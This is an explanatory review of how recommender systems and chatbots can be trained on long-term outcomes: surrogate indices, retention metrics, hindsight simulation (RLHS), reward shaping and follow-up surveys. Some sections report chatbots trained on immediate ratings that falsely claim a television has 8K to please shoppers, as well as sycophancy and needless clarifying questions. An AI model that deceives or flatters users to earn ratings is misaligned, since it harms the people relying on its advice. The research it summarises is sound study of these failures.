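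Economists who study schools and job training have the same difficulty. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. The past data contain people's early measurements, such as visits in the first week, and their late outcome, such as whether they were still active after six months. The test data contain only the early measurements. The first step is to learn from the past data what late outcome to expect:

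h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the late outcome, S the early measurements and X whatever the researchers knew about the person beforehand. The function h is the surrogate index. The second step is to calculate it for everyone in the test and compare the averages:

estimated long-run effect = average h with the change − average h without it

If h is a weighted sum, this means multiplying the change's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight and adding the results.

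Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme whose nine-year results they already had. They hid the late outcomes for one site, Riverside, and learned the index from three others. An estimate based on just six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records came close to the programme's true effect on employment. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than with the real outcomes, because a prediction leaves out much of the luck in each person's later career.

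The method relies on three assumptions. First, the researchers must assign people to groups at random or be able to adjust for the differences between the groups. Second, the early measurements must predict the late outcome in the same way in the past data and in the test. Third, the change must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements. Statisticians call this surrogacy. The researchers can't check it with the two sets of data, because these never record both the change and the late outcome for the same person.

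### A notification that backfires

Suppose a company's past data show that the share of users still active after six months is 40%, plus 5 percentage points for each weekly visit. The company tests extra notifications, which bring people back more often but also annoy them, and the annoyance lowers retention by 8 points.

| | Without extra notifications | With extra notifications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
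| Visits per week | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Predicted share active after six months | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| True share active after six months | 60% | 57% | −3 points |

A company using the index would choose a change that drives people away, because annoyance reduces retention without first affecting visits. A larger test would only make the company more confident in that wrong choice.

Adding a measurement to the index can help. Suppose the extra notifications raise the share of people who switch notifications off from 5% to 25%, and that in past data those people were 30 points less likely to stay. The index then subtracts 6 points (20% of 30), which changes its prediction from a 5-point rise to a 1-point fall. The direction is now right, but the estimate is still too optimistic because some annoyed people never open the settings.

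The weight on visits may also be wrong. People with plenty of free time may visit more and stay longer, so a visit prompted by a notification could add 1 point instead of 5. The true effect would then be 1 − 8 = −7 points. Sigerson and colleagues say platforms should expect this kind of bias when they learn an index from ordinary usage data. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such data often misjudged the long-term effect, and sometimes got its sign wrong.

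Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If a company learns from informative adverts that clicks predict purchases, it will overrate a clickbait advert, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Counting the time people then spend on the seller's site reduces the error.

### How often do short tests mislead?

The specialists at the workshop mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They also thought published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals make more interesting papers. Some of the best evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to predict effects on day 63. Their simple index, built from early values of the outcome they wanted to predict, led to the same statistical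 conclusion as the measured day-63 effects about 95% of the time.

That figure overstates how well the index identifies improvements. If most changes have no detectable effect on either date, the index and the day-63 results will usually agree. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results, the index would have identified only 65% to 79%.

Netflix has also learned a proxy from earlier tests instead of from ordinary usage. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company evaluated the proxy on 123 past tests and has since calculated it for 257. Because the tests assigned people at random, the differences between groups reflect the effect of each change rather than who had free time. The specialists preferred this approach, but few platforms have run enough long tests to use it.

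The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues collected are important here because several concern the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one for clickbait, from some users' ranking | Most measures of activity higher after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
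| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

Reversals may be common among changes like these even if they are rare across all tests. A company that launches whatever wins a three-week test would have rejected YouTube's change, even though it eventually raised watch time.

Short tests can also get the size of an effect badly wrong. On social media, a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, a one-week test would show about 15% of the final effect and a two-month test about 75%.

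In 2015, Hohnhold and colleagues at Google studied "ad blindness". Showing more adverts brings in money immediately, but people who see poor ones learn to ignore adverts in general. To measure this learning, the researchers showed two groups different adverts for a while, then showed both the same ones and compared how often they clicked. The effects fitted a simple exponential curve well, rising steeply at first and then levelling off, so Google could estimate the final loss from the early weeks. It used the findings to halve the number of adverts in mobile search.

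The effects can take a long time to level off, though. Google found that learned effects on mobile phones were still growing after many weeks, and at Pandora the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

### Rewarding what people do next

A company can use a good forecast to choose which version of its feed to launch, but ranking the feed still requires a score for each post. In 2022, Yuyan Wang and colleagues at Google looked for behaviour within a visit that is associated with long-term use, so that they could reward a recommender for it straight away. Their signals included spending a long time on an item and coming back to it later. The Pinterest team say these don't transfer well to a service made up mostly of images, where saving or downloading is more informative.

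The Pinterest researchers looked for their own signals in what occasional users did on the day before a possible change in their habits. They started with 174 measures of activity and expanded these to about a thousand combinations. At first, clicking on many images and dipping into many topics seemed to predict regular use. Once the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen and for that person's usual behaviour, both became bad signs, while saving images and exploring a topic in depth remained good ones.

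Pinterest now rewards an image for what the user does after opening it. The next action counts in full, and each later one is multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. Suppose a save is worth 1, a download 2 and anything else 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. If a user opens an image, looks at a second, saves it, looks at a third and downloads it, the first image's reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.9³ × 2 = 2.36, whereas it would be 0 if only immediate saves counted.

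Although this reward is measured over a longer period, the ranker learns to predict it for each image and doesn't plan a sequence of images. This limits the incentive to change users' tastes for the sake of later rewards.

In a live test lasting a few weeks, the new reward raised "successful sessions", meaning visits with at least one action such as a save or a search, by 0.36%. Weekly users rose by 0.1%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest method, which gives credit for saves that people later come back to, and reports that it also raised the number of active users by 0.1%. Gains of this size are normal for a mature product, and on a service with 500 million users, 0.1% is about half a million people.

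Pinterest had more trouble with a penalty, which marked down images that people opened and left within a second without doing anything further. The overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were engaging less and coming back less often. These users decide faster, so the one-second limit counted some of their real interest as rejection. Pinterest cut the limit for them to half a second, and in a month-long test both they and regular users did better.

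The case for Pinterest's main reward depends on two linked correlations. Visits with deeper actions tend to be longer, and longer visits tend to be followed by a quicker return. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove causation. They also call the trail of related images a "rabbit hole", and a reward for going deeper could favour images that just keep people browsing as well as valuable ones. Counting only saves, downloads and screenshots reduces this risk somewhat, since these take more thought than scrolling.

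### Asking people whether they will return

Meta used a survey, shown straight after a video, to ask people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe how they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether each answer helped to predict if the person would be back the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
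|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other data | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "How likely are you to return for more like this?" | 83.0% |
| The same, plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "Does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

Since few people answer surveys, Meta trained a model to estimate the probability p that a given user would say they were likely to return. The ranker then adjusts its usual score:

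- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, it leaves the score alone.

A video with a p of 0.18 therefore loses 0.2β, while one with a p of 0.5 keeps its place.

In a 14-day live test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, which was barely distinguishable from chance. Reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" taps by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish any longer-run benefit to users.

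### What a new target changes

In shopping search, Alibaba's ranker already predicts whether a user will click on an item, put it in the basket or buy it, and how much they will spend. DCEO learns how to weigh these predictions to increase spending over several days. An actor model chooses weights for 17 predictions, and the weighted sum becomes an extra score for each item. A critic model forecasts a user's later spending from the average score of the items they saw. Training then adjusts the actor so that raising this average by 5% increases the critic's forecast as much as possible.

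This differs from choosing the score that best predicts spending. A score might predict spending well because it picks out rich customers, but showing people more high-scoring items would not make them richer. By the critic's estimate, a 5% rise in the score increased spending by 2.2% when the researchers trained the actor to predict spending, and by 3.1% when they trained it for the score's effect on spending. Adding a second training signal to steady the process raised the estimated increase to 5.3%.

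Zhang and colleagues also trained the system on different targets. The table shows the average weight the system gave to some of the predictions, which the researchers rescaled to make the weights comparable.

| Target over four days | Click | Purchase above 10 after a click | Purchase above 1,000 after a click | All other predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
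| Number of purchases | 0.531 | 0.256 | 0 | 0.213 |
| Money spent | 0.404 | 0.154 | 0.205 | 0.237 |

When the company's goal is clicks, the system learns to rank almost entirely by predicted clicks. When the goal is purchases, nearly half the weight moves to other factors, and when the goal is spending, the system also starts to favour expensive items. Predicted clicks keep a large weight in all three cases, perhaps because people who look at more items find more to buy.

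In this system, lengthening the horizon changed the weight on clicks less than changing the target did. With money spent as the target, the weight rose from 0.331 with a one-day horizon to 0.404 with a four-day horizon. Switching the target from clicks to purchases changed it by 0.468. However, four days is too short to show what a horizon of months would do.

In a 41-day live test, DCEO raised spending by 0.36% compared with a conventional score based on expected spending. This test is better evidence than the critic's estimates, which come from past usage data and could have the same bias as a surrogate index. But DCEO's target is still Alibaba's revenue, and the test doesn't show whether customers were happy with what they bought.

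### Returning without being better off

Retention doesn't always show that users value a feed. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research showing that people may return out of habit, out of compulsion or because they have no alternative. Users may also keep returning after a feed becomes less valuable to them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, for example, a user whose utility has fallen from 5 to 2 still comes back.

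Meta's survey results support the same conclusion. Meta asked people whether a video was worth their time, which is close to what someone designing a feed for users would want to know, but the answers did not help predict whether people came back. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention would drop that one.

Even so, retention is a better target than clicks. Facebook's experience with clickbait suggests that people eventually use a feed less when its quality drops, so a company that tracked activity over two years would have had a commercial reason to keep the quality terms. The criticism of retention applies most to people who would return whatever the feed showed them.

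Most platforms leave users to set up their own break reminders. Saig and Rosenfeld proposed in 2023 that the recommender should instead learn when to suggest a break. They borrowed ecologists' equations for predators and prey to model how interest drives consumption and consumption uses up interest. A well-timed break lets interest recover, so the person keeps using the service for longer. They tested the method on partly simulated data, not on live users.

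Suppose one user watches for 60 minutes a day, tires of the app and deletes it after 20 days. With a reminder at 40 minutes, the same user would have stayed for 60 days. A second user watches compulsively and will stay for 60 days with or without the reminder.

| | Minutes over 60 days, no breaks | Minutes over 60 days, with breaks |
|---|---|---|
| User who tires of the app | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Compulsive user | 3,600 | 2,400 |

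A system that maximises total viewing over 60 days would suggest breaks to the first user but never to the second, who probably needs them more.

A company can check for this problem by asking users about regret. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats it as a warning sign when a meaningful number of users regret their time on a platform or report losing self-control, and suggests that outsiders run the surveys. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 Harris poll that reportedly found almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer said this of YouTube or Netflix. Retention figures alone would not have revealed this difference, because all of these companies want people to come back.

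### Signals other than engagement

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep using behaviour but rely more on the kinds that indicate what a person wants on reflection. They judge a signal by whether the user acted deliberately or on impulse, how much effort it took, whether the user stated a preference or the platform inferred one, and how many ways it can be interpreted. Choosing a setting or answering a survey does well on most of these criteria, whereas even a long comment, which takes effort, may be an impulsive rant.

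The best of these signals are also the scarcest, since few people change their settings. Platforms can survey a small sample of users and predict everyone else's answers, as Meta did when Facebook asked users whether a post was "good for the world". Moehring and colleagues report that combining survey answers with engagement data has raised users' self-reported satisfaction.

How a platform asks people what they want also affects the feed they get. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, feeds built from interviews contained about a quarter fewer posts that people disliked than the baseline feed did. Feeds built from a structured form did no better than the baseline. *Compass* lets people say what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. Its users' feeds contained more of what they had asked for, and they spent a larger share of their watch time on it, which suggests that their requests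 reflected what they were willing to watch. Neither result shows whether people were better off months later.

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts, tests in which a group of users keeps the old design for at least 12 months while everyone else gets the year's changes. The platform would compare how many people in each group were still active after one, six and twelve months, how satisfied they were, and how they scored on measures of harm such as poor well-being. Product teams would have to show that people who got the year's changes were better off than those who kept the old design.

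Some platforms already run holdout tests like this, and a few have published results. Meta has reported on users who saw no adverts for years, and Twitter on users who kept an unpersonalised feed. Facebook also used a holdout to test its quality terms, and the two-year result is the clearest evidence in this area that a change can look good for a month and then backfire.

A holdout covering a year's changes measures only their combined effect, so a company still needs shorter tests or a surrogate index to tell which ones helped. A company could make its new design look good by neglecting the old one, for example by not retraining the models behind it, so Moehring and colleagues want independent auditors to check both designs. If the company compares only how many people are still active, a change that makes the feed harder to stop using will count as an improvement even after 12 months.

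## How can a chatbot be trained on the later consequences of its advice?

Unlike a company that runs a feed, which can see in its logs whether people come back, a company that runs a chatbot usually can't see whether someone who asked about a job offer accepted it or was glad they did. It sees only how people rate the advice at the end of the conversation, when they are still guessing how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a chatbot can therefore score well by raising people's hopes instead of giving good advice. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what the person does next and how it turns out before collecting a rating.

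### Foresight and hindsight

Advice is useful because of what people do with it. Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the discounted sum of the rewards that follow the conversation. Nobody knows this sum when the conversation ends, so a rating given then has to be based on an estimate.

- Foresight value is the utility the person expects, given what they believe after talking to the chatbot.
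- Hindsight value is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts, given what the person then does.

In the paper's shopping experiments, a customer's utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy something that lacks a feature they need. If they buy something suitable, their utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and thinks there is a 95% chance that whatever the chatbot says about a set is true. If the chatbot says that a set is the cheapest one with 8K, the shopper's expected value from buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

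| What the chatbot says | What the shopper does | Foresight value | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely, that a set has 8K | Buys it | 0.9 | −1 |
| Truthfully, that no set has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| That a suitable $500 set is the cheapest, when a $400 one would do | Buys it | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The false claim scores higher than the truth (0.9 to 0) when ratings are based on foresight, but lower (−1 to 0) when they are based on hindsight.

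This works only if the chatbot's words don't directly affect the simulated outcome. If the world model's prompt included the conversation, the model might predict from the false claim that the customer will happily watch 8K films, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the prompt, so it can affect the outcome only by changing what the customer buys. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't raise its score by causing them.

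### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and also served as the world model. It talked to two chatbots, made its choices and then picked the service it preferred. In the hindsight version, it was told whether its choices met its needs before it picked a service. Each setting had 10,000 such comparisons for training.

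With ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The table shows Llama-2-7B's final scores as a shopping adviser, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

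Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing. It told one customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the store's data did not specify the resolution. The hindsight version recommended the cheapest set that definitely had 8K, at $1,438. The last row of the table shows that most of the gain remained with a much weaker world model, which supports the argument about independence.

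The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Everyone rated the service, buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
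| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that tested these chatbots in the usual way would have found almost no difference between them, because the first ratings were nearly equal.

The training also affected tasks other than shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight, so hindsight mainly avoided the drop seen with immediate feedback. On hallucination tests from another benchmark, TrustLLM, hindsight training raised the score from 44% to 50%. It reduced sycophancy only slightly. The share of answers that shifted with the user's stated preferences fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

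### What hindsight can miss

These models are far smaller than the chatbots most people use, and all their training feedback came from simulated customers. To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues had thirty participants judge each of ten shopping scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer every time. But shopping for a required feature has a clear right answer, and people may agree less on questions such as whether someone should leave a partner.

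The consequences were also short. One fact settles whether a television has 8K, and participants learned it within minutes. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees only the first N steps after a conversation, the missing remainder can distort the comparison between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a week, weekly rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the total reward is at most 10. A rater who sees ten weeks could be wrong by up to 3.1. That maximum error falls to 1.1 after 20 weeks and 0.05 after 50. Judging career advice might require simulating most of a year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simply asking a world model what happens may not capture consequences that unfold in stages.

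Hindsight feedback also corrects only the mistakes that people discover. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that a $950 model was the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer's utility was therefore 770/950, or 0.81. The simulated customers in training learned only about the product they had bought, so the training did little to penalize this kind of omission. In another version of the training, customers learned about every option, which should remove this problem.

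Something similar happens in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used an automatic classifier to search more than 500,000 conversations rated by Claude users for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". When users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, probably because users had not noticed that the beliefs were false.

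The ratings are low partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. Later ratings also won't reveal a harm that the user never notices. A simulation could reveal it if the world model has the relevant facts, as it does for televisions. It is much harder to supply the facts about whether a user's partner is "toxic".

An ordinary reward model may not fill this gap. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited users to hand over their judgement, for example about a moral question. When they picked the replies that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest, the share that took over the user's judgement changed little.

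### Three kinds of training signal

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an opt-in mode for long-term well-being, and they consider what could replace the single rating. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals.

The easiest training signal to collect is a score for whether each reply has features that psychologists link to well-being. A grader could check whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider the other person's view, and comforts them without endorsing their interpretation. This requires no follow-up with users, but researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. Otherwise a chatbot could learn to add "How might they see it?" to every reply, whether or not it helps.

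A model that reads part of a conversation and predicts its eventual outcome is harder to build because it has to learn from conversations with recorded outcomes. It resembles the surrogate index that companies use for feeds and can fail in the same way. If users who sounded cheerful in past conversations usually did well later, the model may reward a chatbot for making users sound cheerful.

The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by their results and prefer those that leave people with less regret or more clarity. Developers don't have to work out which reply made the difference, but they do have to follow up with people and record what happened.

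Anderson and colleagues would combine these signals with separate targets for truthfulness and for the user's control over decisions. They would also set explicit limits on behaviour such as manipulation.

### Spreading one late reward over a conversation

A reward that arrives months later gives little guidance about individual replies. Anderson and colleagues suggest using the outcome-predicting model to provide earlier rewards through potential-based shaping, a technique that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. It gives every stage of a conversation a number, its potential Φ, such as the predicted chance that the user will be glad of their decision. After each reply, training adds this reward:

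F = γ × Φ(next stage) − Φ(current stage)

When γ is 1, F is the change in the prediction. Suppose the final reward is 1 if the user is glad of their decision three months later and 0 if not, and the prediction starts at 0.5. One chatbot opens with an awkward question and the user eventually makes a good decision, while another opens with praise and the user makes a bad one.

| | First reply | Second reply | Last reply and outcome | Total |
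|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward question: prediction | 0.4 | 0.7 | Glad | |
| Awkward question: reward | −0.1 | +0.3 | 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Praise: prediction | 0.6 | 0.3 | Not glad | |
| Praise: reward | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | −0.5 |

The first conversation scores 1 point more than the second, as it would without shaping. Each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Only the starting prediction remains, and it lowers both totals by 0.5. The model wrongly predicted a better result from the praise, but this error did not affect the difference between the totals.

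*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) derives that, in general, the added rewards over T steps sum to γ^T × Φ(last stage) − Φ(first stage). The potential must be zero once the conversation ends, or a conversation that ended on a high prediction would keep unearned credit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a system can't raise its total by repeatedly returning to the same states. A chatbot that repeatedly upset and then comforted a user would gain nothing from the added rewards, because every rise in the prediction would follow an equal fall.

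Because the added rewards cancel, shaping cannot correct a bad target. If the final reward is a thumbs-up, shaping helps the chatbot learn to earn thumbs-ups. Anderson and colleagues likewise say that shaping helps assign credit but does not help specify the objective. The guarantee also depends on eventually collecting the real outcome. If a company never does so and treats the last prediction as the final reward, errors in that prediction become part of the target.

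The choice of potential still affects how well a system learns. According to *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), an ideal potential is the best total reward still available from each stage. A model that predicts outcomes could only approximate this. A poor potential can mislead a system during training. In an example from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, an agent crosses a grid with lava, and the potential depends on the straight-line distance to the goal. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in added reward, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because it ends the episode. The added rewards even out over the episode, but a system that is still learning might try the lava first.

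### Looking a few turns ahead

Some consequences of a reply appear within the same conversation, so researchers can study them without waiting months. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by where the conversation is likely to end up. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the results:

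score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final product with a reference solution. Length counts the text that the user reads and writes, and λ sets the size of the penalty for it. Interactivity is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code immediately but guesses the details wrong, and another asks what the user needs. A model that judged helpfulness rated the immediate code higher. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the other reply had not yet provided any. With two further turns simulated, the question scored much higher.

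Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. In tests with simulated users, the trained model answered 16.5% of hard maths problems correctly, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and solved 13% of coding tasks, compared with 11%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people took 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original.

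On another test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it also asked more needless questions, answering only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some participants complained of having to repeat information. Rewarding interactivity could also encourage conversations that are merely engaging, although the penalty for length works against this.

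This approach leaves out everything that happens after the conversation. Someone who writes a personal statement with the assistant gives a score before any university has read the statement. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on real conversations instead of simulated ones, but its feedback also comes from what users write to the chatbot, not from what later happens to them. Many researchers simulate users partly because reinforcement learning can take a very large number of trial conversations, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains.

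### Consequences that take weeks

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 AI models on the delayed results of their own decisions by having them buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that received too little reduced their orders weeks later. Only three of the models made more money on average than a fixed buying rule.

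The models often failed to connect a delayed loss to its cause, and rarely acted in time when they did. In a closer analysis of nine models, they recognized that their own short deliveries had reduced orders in 21% of the simulated quarters where this happened. They also protected all the customers within three days in only 4% of those quarters. In early training experiments, rewarding a day's restocking decisions raised the daily scores but lowered profit over the 90 days.

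Bansal and colleagues then trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the final result. They restored a saved morning late in the quarter and had the model continue from it four times. A continuation earned a reward only if it finished with more profit than the original run. Each continuation had the same history and random events, so any difference in profit came from the model's later decisions.

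In a business it had not trained on, the model cancelled its protection of customers about once a quarter, down from nearly six times before training. It lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 before, but the difference could be due to chance. Keeping the promise to customers also revealed that the model held too little stock and spent heavily on emergency supplies.

*ReLiveGym* (2026) replays real events over several weeks. After each simulated day, the agent receives a record of its earlier commitments, what happened, and figures such as its number of false alarms. This gives the agent hindsight without retraining it. But both projects look at the consequences of an agent's own work, and neither tests whether a person benefits from following a chatbot's advice.

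### Following up real people

Companies could ask users what happened after the chatbot advised them. Anderson and colleagues propose optional follow-ups days or weeks later, first to evaluate chatbots and then, if the measures prove reliable, to train them. The follow-ups could include existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and questions about the particular decision.

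Critics object that the answers will be too noisy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which people who discussed emotional issues with an AI ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two versions of a chatbot, a company would need to survey about 4,400 people per version, once each, by a standard calculation. That might be feasible for a popular chatbot, but not for comparing thousands of pairs of replies.

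Follow-ups can still reveal useful differences. Luettgau and colleagues reached about 95% of their participants again after two to three weeks. Those whose chatbot had access to their personal details reported higher well-being than those who received less personal advice, although neither kind of advice improved well-being more than a chat about hobbies did in the long run. But these participants had signed up for a study, and ordinary users have less reason to reply. Those who do may be unusually pleased or angry.

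The choice of outcome matters too. *Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week randomised study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Its users came to believe more strongly that their activity was good for their health, but data from wearable devices showed no clear advantage over an app without the chatbot. With only 54 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, a company that relied on users' survey answers would have been more confident in the chatbot than the activity data justified.

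Even reliable answers would not show which of the chatbot's replies contributed to the outcome. Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot shows only which version leads to better outcomes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests having a language model look back from a successful result and judge which steps contributed to it. This is easier for an agent's task than for a career decision, because the record of the task contains most of what mattered. Researchers also cannot rerun part of a user's life the way Bansal and colleagues could rerun the same morning four times.

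Companies would also need to know more about people's lives to attribute later outcomes to a chatbot's advice more accurately. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they often could not tell whether anyone had acted on Claude's advice. A company that linked conversations over months and asked about marriages, debts and health would learn more, but it would hold a very sensitive record.

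Anderson and colleagues accept that outcomes are difficult to measure and that demanding data on them could encourage surveillance. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. To limit surveillance, they want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. Their argument is a good reason to check outcomes, but it doesn't show that a small amount of voluntary data would be enough to train a chatbot. Methods like RLHS simulate outcomes instead of collecting data about them, which makes them attractive for sensitive subjects, although simulated outcomes are also hardest to trust on those subjects.

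## How can costs to third parties be counted in the objective?

A chatbot trained on how its users fare months later could still learn to help them at other people's expense. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on anyone else. They call it socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

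In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted wants to avoid racial bias in a CV-screening tool, so he leaves race out of its data. The tool infers race from names and addresses and is biased anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, which better engineering could fix. In another example, Mark builds a recommender that maximises engagement, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and does not change it. The system does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment. Korinek and Balwit expect such cases to need outside pressure from laws, markets or social norms.

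Anyone who wants to count harm to third parties has to find it and then decide how much it matters. Finding it can be hard because a system's users often have no reason to report it.

### Costs that no user's rating reveals

People sometimes use a product only because everyone around them does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). When few people use a platform, someone who dislikes it can ignore it. As more friends join, that person misses more news and worries more about being left out. Eventually the person is better off joining than staying away, but was happiest when nobody used the platform.

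The researchers tested this on more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, and then made some real offers at randomly chosen prices. Students also said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university to deactivate together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for current users:

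| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, with others also asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

If life on a campus without TikTok is valued at $0, these averages put a current user at −$24 and a user who quits alone at −$79. Usage figures make the app look valuable because staying is $55 better than quitting alone, but they don't show the $24 loss. People who don't use the platforms leave no ratings, yet 83% of those without TikTok and 56% of those without Instagram would pay something to have that platform switched off on campus.

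The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where only 46% of users put a negative value on the platform. Even among TikTok users, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, though 60% would pay for a campus-wide break. A month's break that everyone shares may be more attractive than losing an app for good. Students may also feel more social pressure than older people.

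To discover this trap, a company could ask people whether they would prefer that nobody in their circle had a particular feature. Asking whether they enjoyed their feed would not reveal it, because each person answers taking everyone else's use as given. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results most strongly support restricting designs that increase the fear of being left out. They asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they stayed on it, and 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave this fear as their main reason.

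Shared knowledge is another case. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of the specific situation. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gains both. Fixing the bug benefits the programmer, while a public explanation of it mostly benefits others. If an AI system supplies the fix, the programmer has less reason to investigate, and the public explanation never appears. Later programmers then have less general knowledge, so they also gain less from investigating and do less of it.

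Everyone in the model uses AI sensibly and would rate it well. The cost falls on later generations, who inherit less knowledge. If X is the stock of general knowledge, it changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + new knowledge) + d

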